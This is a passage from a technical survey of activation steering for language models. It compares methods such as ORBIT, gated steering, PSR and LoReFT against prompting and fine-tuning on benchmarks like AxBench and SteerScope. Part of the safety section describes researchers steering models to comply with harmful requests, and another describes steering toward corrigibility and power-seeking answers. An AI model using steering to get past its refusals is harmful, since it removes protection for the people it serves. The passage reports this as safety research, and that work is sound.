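ORBIT kept most of its effect on traits as more of them were steered at once. On tones, its gain fell by four fifths as the number of targets rose from one to three, and ended close to that of plain addition. Conflicting tones were hard to combine. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards concise and expert tones together, the concise score rose only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert score from 7.50 to 7.69. Raising one tone while suppressing another was much easier. The casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, though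 coherence dropped from 95 to 84 out of 100.

Most of ORBIT's effect seems to come from the boost rather than the rotation. For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost added. When sycophancy was paired with empathy, simpler ways of combining separate rotations left sycophancy at about its unsteered level, whereas ORBIT raised both traits. Ghasemi and colleagues credit the joint subspace for this difference, but the simpler methods also lacked the boost, which may explain part of it.

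### Strengths from the output, directions from a classifier

Scalena and colleagues found that fading out steering strength on one schedule works badly for some properties, such as formality. Their method, dynamic activation composition, instead resets each property's strength at every generation step. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the property's vector, using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If steering would change the odds between an English and an Italian word from 90:10 to 10:90, the divergence is 1.76, so the vector is needed. Once the answer is in Italian, steering might change the odds only from 15:85 to 10:90. The divergence is then about 0.01, and the vector can be almost switched off. In Mistral 7B, the method kept strong control over all the chosen properties, such as language and safety, with little loss of fluency.

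K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaces the separate vectors with one classifier trained to recognise all the behaviours from an activation. If S(h) is a score that is high when the classifier detects every wanted behaviour, the edit is a step uphill:

h ← h + α∇S(h).

With a nonlinear classifier, the gradient depends on the activation h, so the steering direction can change with what h already contains. If the classifier is linear and the score adds up its outputs, the gradient is the same for every h, and the method reduces to adding fixed vectors.

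K-Steering may be able to do better than its poor results in the table. Oozeer and colleagues report that several small gradient steps improve steering, but Ghasemi and colleagues used only one, though they did use a nonlinear classifier with three layers.

### Training the gates together

Dynamic activation composition sets each strength without allowing for the changes that the other edits make, as Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. Their own method starts from the gates of contextual linear activation steering, which compute a strength from the current activation. At every layer, it applies

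h ← h + Σ (wₐ·h + bₐ)dₐ,

where dₐ is a fixed difference-in-means direction for attribute a, and wₐ and bₐ are trained. Each gate first trains alone on 60 examples. The gates for a combination then train together, with all the edits active, so each one learns from activations that the others have already changed. A sequential version freezes the first gate and adapts only the second.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. They paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, serious, formal or informal, for a total of 126 pairs. They also tested 108 triples of a language, a style and a safety-related behaviour. The score is a harmonic mean of success on each attribute and, for most behaviours, relevance to the question.

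| Method | One attribute | Language and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 80.3% | 72.4% |
| Constant strengths | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1% | 64.8% |
| Gates trained in sequence | – | 78.3% |
| Gates trained jointly | – | 82.5% |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2% |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2% |

Some drop in the score is expected when going from one attribute to two, because a weak result on either attribute lowers it. But the score fell by 25 points with constant strengths and 19 with separately trained gates, compared with only 8 with prompting. Overlap between the steering directions is unlikely to be the main reason, since they were close to perpendicular. The success of joint training suggests that the separately trained gates failed because they were applied to activations unlike those in their training.

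The comparison with constant strengths is less fair. Gurgurov and colleagues tuned each constant for one attribute, then added the edits at every layer without retuning the constants, whereas the joint gates were trained on each pair of attributes. Retuning the constants for each pair might close part of the gap. The K-Steering baseline used a linear classifier, so the comparison didn't test K-Steering's main advantage.

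In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training also made the gates overlap more in when they were active, while the share of cases in which two gates had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. A negative gate pushes the activation away from its own attribute's direction, so the trained gates no longer act independently and seem closer to a single edit learned for that particular pair. The average score in this model was 83.2% when joint training started from the single-attribute gates, 72.1% when it started from random gates, and 45.4% with constant strengths.

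The drawback is that each new combination needs its own training run, but the behaviour directions don't have to be recomputed for each language. Directions computed from English text worked in the other eight languages, and the trained edits also worked in six languages absent from training, including Hindi and Czech.

### Which combinations still failed

Informal writing was the most persistent problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the joint gates averaged 98% when they combined a language with formal writing, but 20% when they combined one with informal writing. The informal score was 62% in Qwen2.5-3B and below 2% in Aya-Expanse-8B.

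The gate or its training examples are a more likely cause of this failure than interference from the language vector, because a single gate trained for informality averaged only 15% across the nine models, while a constant vector averaged 48%.

In Aya-Expanse-8B, the joint gates also did poorly on humour (54%) and on answering without visible reasoning (27%). ORBIT's average over all pairs was 11 points lower in this model, but it did better on all three difficult behaviours, with 67% for informality, 74% for humour and 48% for no visible reasoning. The method with the best average can therefore be a poor choice for a particular combination.

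### How many behaviours at once

These experiments steer at most five behaviours at once, and they provide only weak evidence that all five can work together. In van der Weij and colleagues' test, only two of the five behaviours kept their full effect. Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards all five tones, and ORBIT scored 4.90 out of 10, compared with 4.58 for adding vectors. They give no unsteered score for five tones, but the unsteered model scored 5.16 for three, so 4.90 may not be an improvement. ORBIT's coherence was 82 out of 100, compared with about 90 for the unsteered model in the smaller combinations.

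The evidence for steering three attributes at once is much stronger. On the triples, the jointly trained gates scored at least 80% in every model. Each added attribute still reduced general knowledge somewhat. The next table shows average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks in two Llama models, where guessing would give about 31%.

| Attributes steered | Constant strengths | Gates (joint for two or three) |
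|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

Steering three attributes at once lost 9.5 points with the gates and 31.5 with constant strengths. Of those 31.5 points, 21 were lost when the second attribute was added.

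## How the methods compare with one another, with prompting and with fine-tuning

Most papers that introduce a steering method compare it with only a few others, on models and tasks its developers chose. A few benchmarks give many methods the same test, and on those, steering methods have rarely outperformed prompting.

### AxBench and the lead of prompting

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to test whether steering could replace prompting or fine-tuning for concepts described in free text. They drew 500 concept descriptions for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to contain the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to bring up the concept, and the researchers put this instruction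 before the user's request.

The fine-tuning baselines included full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices and adds their product to some of the weight matrices. The table shows overall scores out of 2.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
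| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Each column has its own set of concepts, which is why even prompting scores differently at two layers of the same model.

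Wu and colleagues conclude that steering performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, but they count LoReFT as fine-tuning. LoReFT edits activations, so it could just as reasonably be called steering. Under that classification, a steering method came second, ahead of full fine-tuning and LoRA, and roughly tied with prompting on the smaller model. The steering methods that performed poorly added a single vector at a single layer.

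Prompting gained much more from the larger model than LoReFT did. At layer 20, prompting's score rose from 0.731 to 1.075, while LoReFT's rose from 0.722 to 0.777. The 9B model is probably better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference in means did best, with an average AUROC of 0.942, slightly above a language model asked to rate the text (0.929). SAE features scored 0.695 when chosen by label and 0.917 when chosen for how well they separated the training examples. Choosing them the second way did not improve steering, where the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

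Several later methods outperform prompting on this measure, including FLAS and the all-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). Both learn from example answers and vary the edit from token to token.

### A second chance for SAE features

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums. A feature predicts a tag, such as "baseball", for a post if it is active on more than a set share of the post's tokens. The researchers scored every feature-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They then dropped rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the output, and kept the best 50 pairs per forum.

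Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, but below prompting. Removing the filter that selected features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, which is surprising because features that detect a concept often do little to make the model produce it.

The test is easier than AxBench in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which they had found a well-matched feature, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and tests which method best produces it. The tags are also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting scored higher on them too. Good features for steering evidently exist, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

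### SteerScope: counting more of the damage

AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues add nine more measures:

- knowledge, language understanding, easy competition mathematics and precise formatting instructions
- susceptibility to common misconceptions, and two scores for social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

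The study tested 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Four are baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The tests that needed fewer resources covered 500 concepts and the others covered 50, but every test of full fine-tuning covered only 20. Most methods with an adjustable strength ran at 14 strengths. The suite's 15 metrics are concept expression, the eleven side effects, retention in other languages and two measures of dependence on training data.

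To combine the side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the width of the metric's scale and take the plain average:

dⱼ = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11.

For metrics where lower is better, the sign is reversed. Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0-to-2 scale, mathematics accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and nothing else changes. The losses are 0.2 and 0.1, and the composite is 0.3/11, or about 0.03. A composite of 0.1 therefore means either losses on many metrics or severe losses on a few.

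In both models, any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest method, all-layer PSR, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, expression and side effects generally rose together. Methods trained on example answers tended to offer better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from activations or take one from an autoencoder, perhaps because only the trained methods use feedback about what the model writes.

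This result leaves prompting unbeaten but doesn't make it the best choice for every purpose, since PSR expressed the concepts more strongly. Yang and colleagues see the ability to express concepts this strongly as the main remaining advantage of steering. In their data, a blunter prompt also seems to provide it, at least in the larger model. This prompt, one of the two prompting baselines, is a fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On English prompts in the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.45 points, compared with 1.41 for PSR and 1.08 for the tailored prompts. It lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for PSR, and did not reduce fluency.

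Weighting the eleven side effects equally is debatable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting on those.

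As a side effect, some weak interventions slightly improved the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect of a small random disturbance wouldn't depend on the direction's sign in this way, so the steered concept probably interacts with what MMLU measures.

### Other languages, and the comparison with fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues also used vectors and prompts made for English to steer answers to the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in overall score across these four languages divided by the gain in English.

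| Method | Gain in English, 2B | Retention, 2B | Gain in English, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Prompting, tailored | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Prompting, fixed sentence | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
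| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

Retention can be misleading when the original gain is small. In the 2B model, FLAS and difference in means retained similar shares of their gains in the other languages, but the remaining gain from FLAS (0.26) was more than twice that from difference in means (0.10).

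Most methods did worse outside English because the answers got worse, not because the concept disappeared. With RePS in the 2B model, for example, the gain in concept expression was 0.92 in English and 0.89 in the other languages, while the loss of relevance grew from 0.48 to 0.82. With FLAS, however, the gain in concept expression itself fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Most methods kept more of their English gain in the 9B model, where difference in means kept 88%.

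In the table, two steering methods, PSR and LoReFT, also outperformed fine-tuning. Both scored higher than LoRA in both models, and full fine-tuning gained 0.73 and 0.59 on the few concepts it covered. The 72 example answers per concept may be too few to justify training weights. The result is consistent with AxBench, where LoReFT also beat LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it may not apply to tasks with thousands of examples.

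### How far SteerScope's ranking carries

Both models are small and date from 2024, and prompting seems to improve more than steering does as models get larger. The targets are mostly narrow topics, so the ranking may not hold for traits such as honesty.

The choice of layer probably hurt some methods. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.178 at layer 20. Prompting and LoReFT scored slightly higher on the layer-20 concepts, so those concepts were no harder and the later layer was a worse place to steer. SteerScope's results for single-layer methods in the 2B model, including their poor retention in other languages, could well be too low, but PSR at all layers doesn't have this problem.

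GPT-4o-mini assigned three of the scores. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, about the same as the correlation between one person's ratings and another's (0.57). Both correlations are moderate, so a small difference between two methods' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

### Where steering did better than prompting

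Steering outperformed prompting in several narrower comparisons. Jointly trained gates were better than prompts at combining a language with a behaviour, and Prefix Steering was better than prompting at producing safe responses and plain-text answers.

Steering can also work better than prompting in small models. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers in 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors from 100 contrastive pairs per property and compared them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the same property. The table shows average scores on news articles for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A lower readability score means simpler language.

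| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, α = 1 | Steering, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Simple language | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At a strength of α = 1, steering was about as effective as a prompt, and it clearly outperformed prompting on topic and sentiment only at α = 2. Summary quality had often begun to fall at that strength. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality held steady up to a strength of about 1.5 in either direction and then declined. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting had almost no effect on quality.

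Under strong steering, the model began to invent facts that suited the target before its text became repetitive. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes reported happy events that were not in the article. The model invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, which concerns style more than content. A fluency score wouldn't catch these inventions, which are arguably worse in a summary than clumsy prose.

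Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, an encouraging or discouraging prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. The combination also worsened the loss of quality at high strengths, but Braun and colleagues judge it the best compromise at moderate ones. SteerScope tested prompts and vectors only separately, so adding weak steering to a prompt might still work better than either alone.

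### Variation between inputs and conditions

All these comparisons use averages, which can hide failures on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues drew attention to this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Braun and colleagues cite that paper, among others, for evidence that steering effects vary widely across inputs and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Such reversals also occurred in the later experiments on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat.

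Conditions also change after someone has chosen a steering strength. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fix one strength per method on calibration data and keep it for everything else. A method then has to pass three tests, which they call gates:

1. It must produce the behaviour reliably on ordinary questions.
2. It must not lower accuracy on general benchmarks by more than a set amount.
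3. It must keep enough of its effect when the prompt changes, for example through an added role, a reworded template or encoding in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

The paper reports full profiles for steering towards refusal with contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, in four models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the first of the three gates. Only contrastive activation addition passed the second, and it did so in all four models.

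The third gate is hard to interpret. It compares the average probability of the target answer under the worst prompt change with the probability on ordinary prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition scored 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.51 on Base64 prompts, a ratio of 0.66, which fails the gate. But guessing between two answers would also score about 0.51, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to decode Base64. Without the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, one can't tell whether the steering stopped working or the model couldn't decode the question.

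A weak initial effect can also produce a high ratio. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B passed the third gate, with a ratio of 0.83. Its score started at only 0.58 and fell to 0.48, which was lower than Llama's.

Milder changes to the prompt give clearer evidence. Adding a role lowered the score for inference-time intervention from 0.83 to 0.68 for hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, but raised it from 0.75 to 0.88 for refusal in the 13B model. Ordinary changes in wording can therefore shift the effect considerably in either direction. The models are old and the questions were all multiple-choice, so these results don't establish how current methods perform, but they are a reason to test a method on the prompts it will be used with.

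### Unintended changes in safety behaviour

Steering one safety-related behaviour can disturb others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with 17 datasets in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to reduce hallucination, to reduce social bias, or, as a test of its safeguards, to comply with harmful requests. They then ran all the other tests and calculated what they call entanglement,

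√( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ),

over the n datasets that steering was not meant to change. If two of four scores move by 10 points in opposite directions and the others stay put, the result is about 7. The squares make improvements count as much as losses, so entanglement measures unpredictability more than harm.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, claims to human-like traits and attempts to prolong a conversation changed far more, with performance on one degrading by 76% in the worst case. Testing only knowledge and reasoning would have missed most of these changes.

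The direction of a change was often hard to predict. Steering models away from contradicting a given document made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Reducing one form of social bias in Qwen sometimes increased another. Steering models to comply with harmful requests made them much more biased in some cases and barely more biased in others.

Siu and colleagues rank combinations of method and model by effectiveness divided by entanglement, and advise against those with negative ratios. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering moved the target behaviour the wrong way, as four of the five methods did for hallucination in Gemma-2-2B. This is worse than side effects outweighing the benefit, which is how Siu and colleagues interpret a negative ratio.

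By default, the researchers discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Removing this check often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing it with a gate like the one in conditional activation steering kept the effect on harmful requests and brought entanglement back towards its earlier level. The gate worked poorly for social bias, probably because questions about bias look much like the ordinary instructions that the gate was meant to leave unsteered.

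### Whether a successful edit recreates a natural state

A steered model can give the right answer without computing it in the usual way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test for this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a puzzle in which the correct effect of an edit is known in advance.

Researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state consists of a position on a two-by-two grid and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves occurred, but the bit also depends on their order. The researchers then changed the activation at a token where the model had just written the bit, so that it represented the opposite value, and left the written text unchanged. If the model uses this activation to compute the next state, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

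It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits along random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the predicted state changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only favoured a particular answer.

Researchers compared the edit to the hidden bit with function vectors, an established way to steer a model towards a task. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate the task, and the method adds it at the last prompt token. In the first version of the puzzle, adding the function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time. Its cosine with the edit to the hidden bit was only 0.25, so the two interventions produced similar answers by changing the model's activations in quite different ways.

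The next experiment used two ordinary language tasks. A Qwen model turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. Each prompt came in two versions, one with correct examples and one with the answers shuffled among the examples. Shih and colleagues started from the shuffled version and tried to restore the correct answer by editing the activations at the last prompt token. A score of 1 means the edit matched the improvement from copying in the correct version's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

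| Edit to the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural change is the distance between the two versions' activations at the chosen layer. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vector worked without recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task unaided.

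One possible reason is that later layers still attend to the shuffled examples and soon overwrite a small correction made at a single layer. Copying the correct activations at every remaining layer prevents this, and restored the right answer on all 64 prompts in each model. This may also help explain why PSR does best when it imitates a prompt's effect at all layers. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one early layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so a natural-sized edit could still succeed at other layers or tokens.

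They also replaced the function vector with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none of the replacements had much positive effect. In Qwen, three of them, including a function vector for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67, while the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random direction scored 0.18. A vector this large can therefore appear to steer towards a task when an unrelated one would work as well, and comparing it only with a random direction would not reveal this.

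## Combinations that few methods have tried

Most steering papers change one or two of the six choices and keep common settings for the rest. The table classifies 15 methods by all six choices.

| Method | Site | Direction | Operation | Strength | Tokens | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Residual stream, one layer | Difference in means | Addition | Fixed | All after the user's prompt | None |
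| Inference-time intervention | 48 attention heads | One per head, from true and false answers | Addition | Fixed multiple of the head's spread | Every generated token | None |
| SAE feature | Residual stream, one layer | Decoder vector | Addition | Fixed | All | None |
| RePS | Residual stream, one layer | Trained on paired answers | Addition, or removal to suppress | Fixed | All | None |
| HyperSteer | Residual stream, one layer | Generated from a description | Addition | Set by the generated vector | All | None |
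| FLAS | Residual stream, one layer | Generated from a description, for each token | Several small steps | End time T | All | None |
| Angular Steering | Inputs to all blocks | Plane built from differences in means | Rotation | Angle | All | Optional |
| ORBIT | Inputs to all blocks | Joint subspace for all behaviours | Rotation and addition | Depends on the activation | Every generated token | One gate per behaviour |
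| Cache steering | Stored keys and values, every layer | Difference in means | Addition | Fixed | One prompt token | None |
| Expert (de)activation | Router scores | Experts used more in one kind of prompt | Raising or lowering scores | Number of experts | All | None |
| Prefix Steering | Residual stream, one layer | Difference in means | Addition or COAST | Fixed | Last prompt token, sometimes a few more | None |
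| Prompt-only vectors | Residual stream | Trained on example answers | Addition | Learned with the vector | Four prompt tokens | None |
| CAST | Residual stream | Contrasting examples | Addition | Fixed | All after the check | Switch that reads the prompt |
| Rewinding | 24 attention heads | Probe weights | Addition | Grows with the risk of error | From ten tokens before the alarm | Classifier that reads the answer |
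| CLAS | Every layer | Difference in means or probe | Addition | Trained function of the activation | All | Built into the strength |

Eleven of these methods mainly add a vector, and ten steer every request. Cache steering, Prefix Steering and prompt-only vectors edit only a few tokens, but none of them checks whether the request needs steering. A switch like CAST's would suit all three. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so a switch could read the last prompt token at one layer and control edits to any prompt token at the next layer. Steering a request by mistake would probably also do less damage, because these methods edit so few tokens.

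### What is missing from the SteerScope catalogue

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues catalogued 33 methods and marked which of ten features each one has. Counting only full marks gives these totals:

| Feature | Methods |
|---|---|
| Contrasting positive and negative examples | 26 |
| Movement along one direction | 18 |
| Edit within a subspace | 8 |
| Strength that adapts to the input | 8 |
| Several steps | 6 |
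| Rotation | 5 |
| Transformed space | 4 |
| Scaling of activations | 4 |
| Module shared between concepts | 3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 |

Ten features form 45 pairs, and no method has both features in 22 of them. The number falls to 17 if partial marks count. Some marks are debatable. For example, Yang and colleagues don't mark Spherical Steering as adapting its strength, although its gate varies the rotation from token to token.

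Some of the missing combinations aren't worth trying. Taking several steps along one fixed direction gives the same result as taking one large step. Rotating towards an SAE feature is possible, but it doesn't help with the main difficulty of using SAE features, which is finding one that produces the concept.

The most promising combinations to try would add contrasting examples to the three shared modules, HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer, none of which uses them. HyperSteer, for example, could be trained with the RePS loss, which learns from paired answers, instead of the language-modelling loss it shares with SSV. Among separately trained vectors, those from RePS steered much better than those from SSV. The change would need no new kind of data, since SteerScope already has paired answers for every concept. HyperSteer may improve by less than the difference between SSV and RePS, because it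 already does about as well as RePS on Gemma-2-9B.

No shared module generates a subspace edit either. LoReFT, which learns a separate subspace edit for each concept, also did better than SSV. A hypernetwork that generated four-dimensional LoReFT edits would have to output about eight times as many numbers as HyperSteer, so it might need more training concepts.

The catalogue also shows no shared module that adapts its strength to the input, though this depends partly on what counts as adapting. One version of HyperSteer reads the steered model's activations, and FLAS computes a different shift for each token. Neither method's training data includes requests that it should not steer. Adding such requests could let a user write a conditional description, such as "be formal when the question is about law".

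DSAS can scale any operation, so it could easily gate an edit in a transformed space, such as HiDRA's. This combination is a lower priority because HiDRA had little effect in SteerScope.

The catalogue doesn't record which components or token positions each method edits, so it can't show gaps in those choices. For example, Yang and colleagues' two SAE methods both edit the residual stream, while *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the idea to attention queries.

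### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer. Sampling several solutions helps only if they differ, but these models often repeat the same mistaken approach. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) steers the model at points where a solution could branch.

The researchers had each model solve 200 mathematics problems and measured its uncertainty about the first token of every reasoning step. At each point in the most uncertain fifth, the model wrote 32 alternative next steps, and a judge model labelled each one as making progress or not. Each direction is the activation for a step that made progress minus the average activation for the steps that did not. The researchers grouped the points by their activations and kept several directions for each group. When the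 model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the closest group, picks one of its directions at random and adds it until the reasoning step ends.

The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks. LED, the strongest competing method on most of these averages, increases variety by using predictions from intermediate layers.

| Qwen3 model | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, steered | Four attempts, unsteered | Four attempts, LED | Four attempts, steered |
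|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| 4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| 8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| 14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

With four attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user would still need a way to pick out the right answer. Most of the gain comes from three of the six benchmarks, which have only 30 problems each. Across those three, steering raised the number of problems the 4B model solved within four attempts from 60 to 71 out of 90. On MATH-500, a larger set on which the model already did well, the gain was 1.2 points.

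Matching the direction to the current activation mattered most. Without it, the four-attempt score fell by up to 5% in relative terms. Eshraghi and colleagues found that uncertainty was a poor guide to which tokens to steer for toxicity and emotion, but an uncertain step in a mathematics solution may be a point where the solution could continue in substantially different ways.

The edits are surprisingly small. Each is a vector of length one multiplied by a strength of at most 1, whereas typical activations in the Qwen model from *Steering grids* were over a thousand times as long. Activations in the Qwen3 models may be much smaller, but a useful test would be whether random vectors of the same length also help by making the solutions more varied. Zhang and colleagues leave other model families, larger models and long-context reasoning for later work.

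### Models with 70 billion parameters

Steering can also work in much larger models, as CLAS did in Llama-3.1-70B. Desai and colleagues steered the same model on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking. At layer 35 of 80, increasing α by 1 raised their measure of preference for the target answer by about 0.7.

Errors in the paper make this result hard to rely on. One table lists results for layers 35 and 62 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has only 32 layers, and another table's caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values. Outside researchers can't check whether steering works as well in the largest closed models, because they have no access to the activations.

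### Models that control robots

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers two robot action models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It uses one SAE feature per task, adapts the steering strength, and determines when to steer. SteerScope's catalogue contains no method that combines all three.

For each task, the researchers recorded 24 attempts and labelled each a success or a failure. To describe how each feature's activation rose and fell, they reduced every three readings to their order. For example, readings of 2, 5 and 3 become "lowest, highest, middle", one of six possible orders. They then chose the feature whose order frequencies best separated successes from failures.

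During a new attempt, the method steers only if it has enough readings for a comparison and the pattern looks more like the failures than the successes. It then picks the steering strength, positive or negative, that should bring the pattern closest to the successes.

| Test | Model | Unsteered success | Steered success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine simulated gripper tasks | π0.5 | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Nine simulated gripper tasks | Fast-WAM | 69.3% | 78.6% |
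| Nine simulated tasks with a robotic hand | π0.5 | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Nine simulated tasks with a robotic hand | Fast-WAM | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| Three tasks on a real robot | π0.5 | 31.1% | 52.2% |

The simulated results come from 200 attempts per task, but the real-robot result comes from only 90 attempts in total. On the real robot, the 12-point lead over the best rival method was not statistically significant.

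In another simulated benchmark, the full method raised the success rate from 23.6% to 36.1%, but without the two gates that decide when to steer, it was only 22.4%. Adapting the strength mattered less, since a fixed strength lowered π0.5's success rate on the gripper tasks by only about 2 points. Each task had its own feature and recordings, so the experiments don't show whether a feature found for one task would help with another.

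### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model typically starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, working on all positions at once. Anyone steering it must therefore choose which steps to intervene at, as well as which positions.

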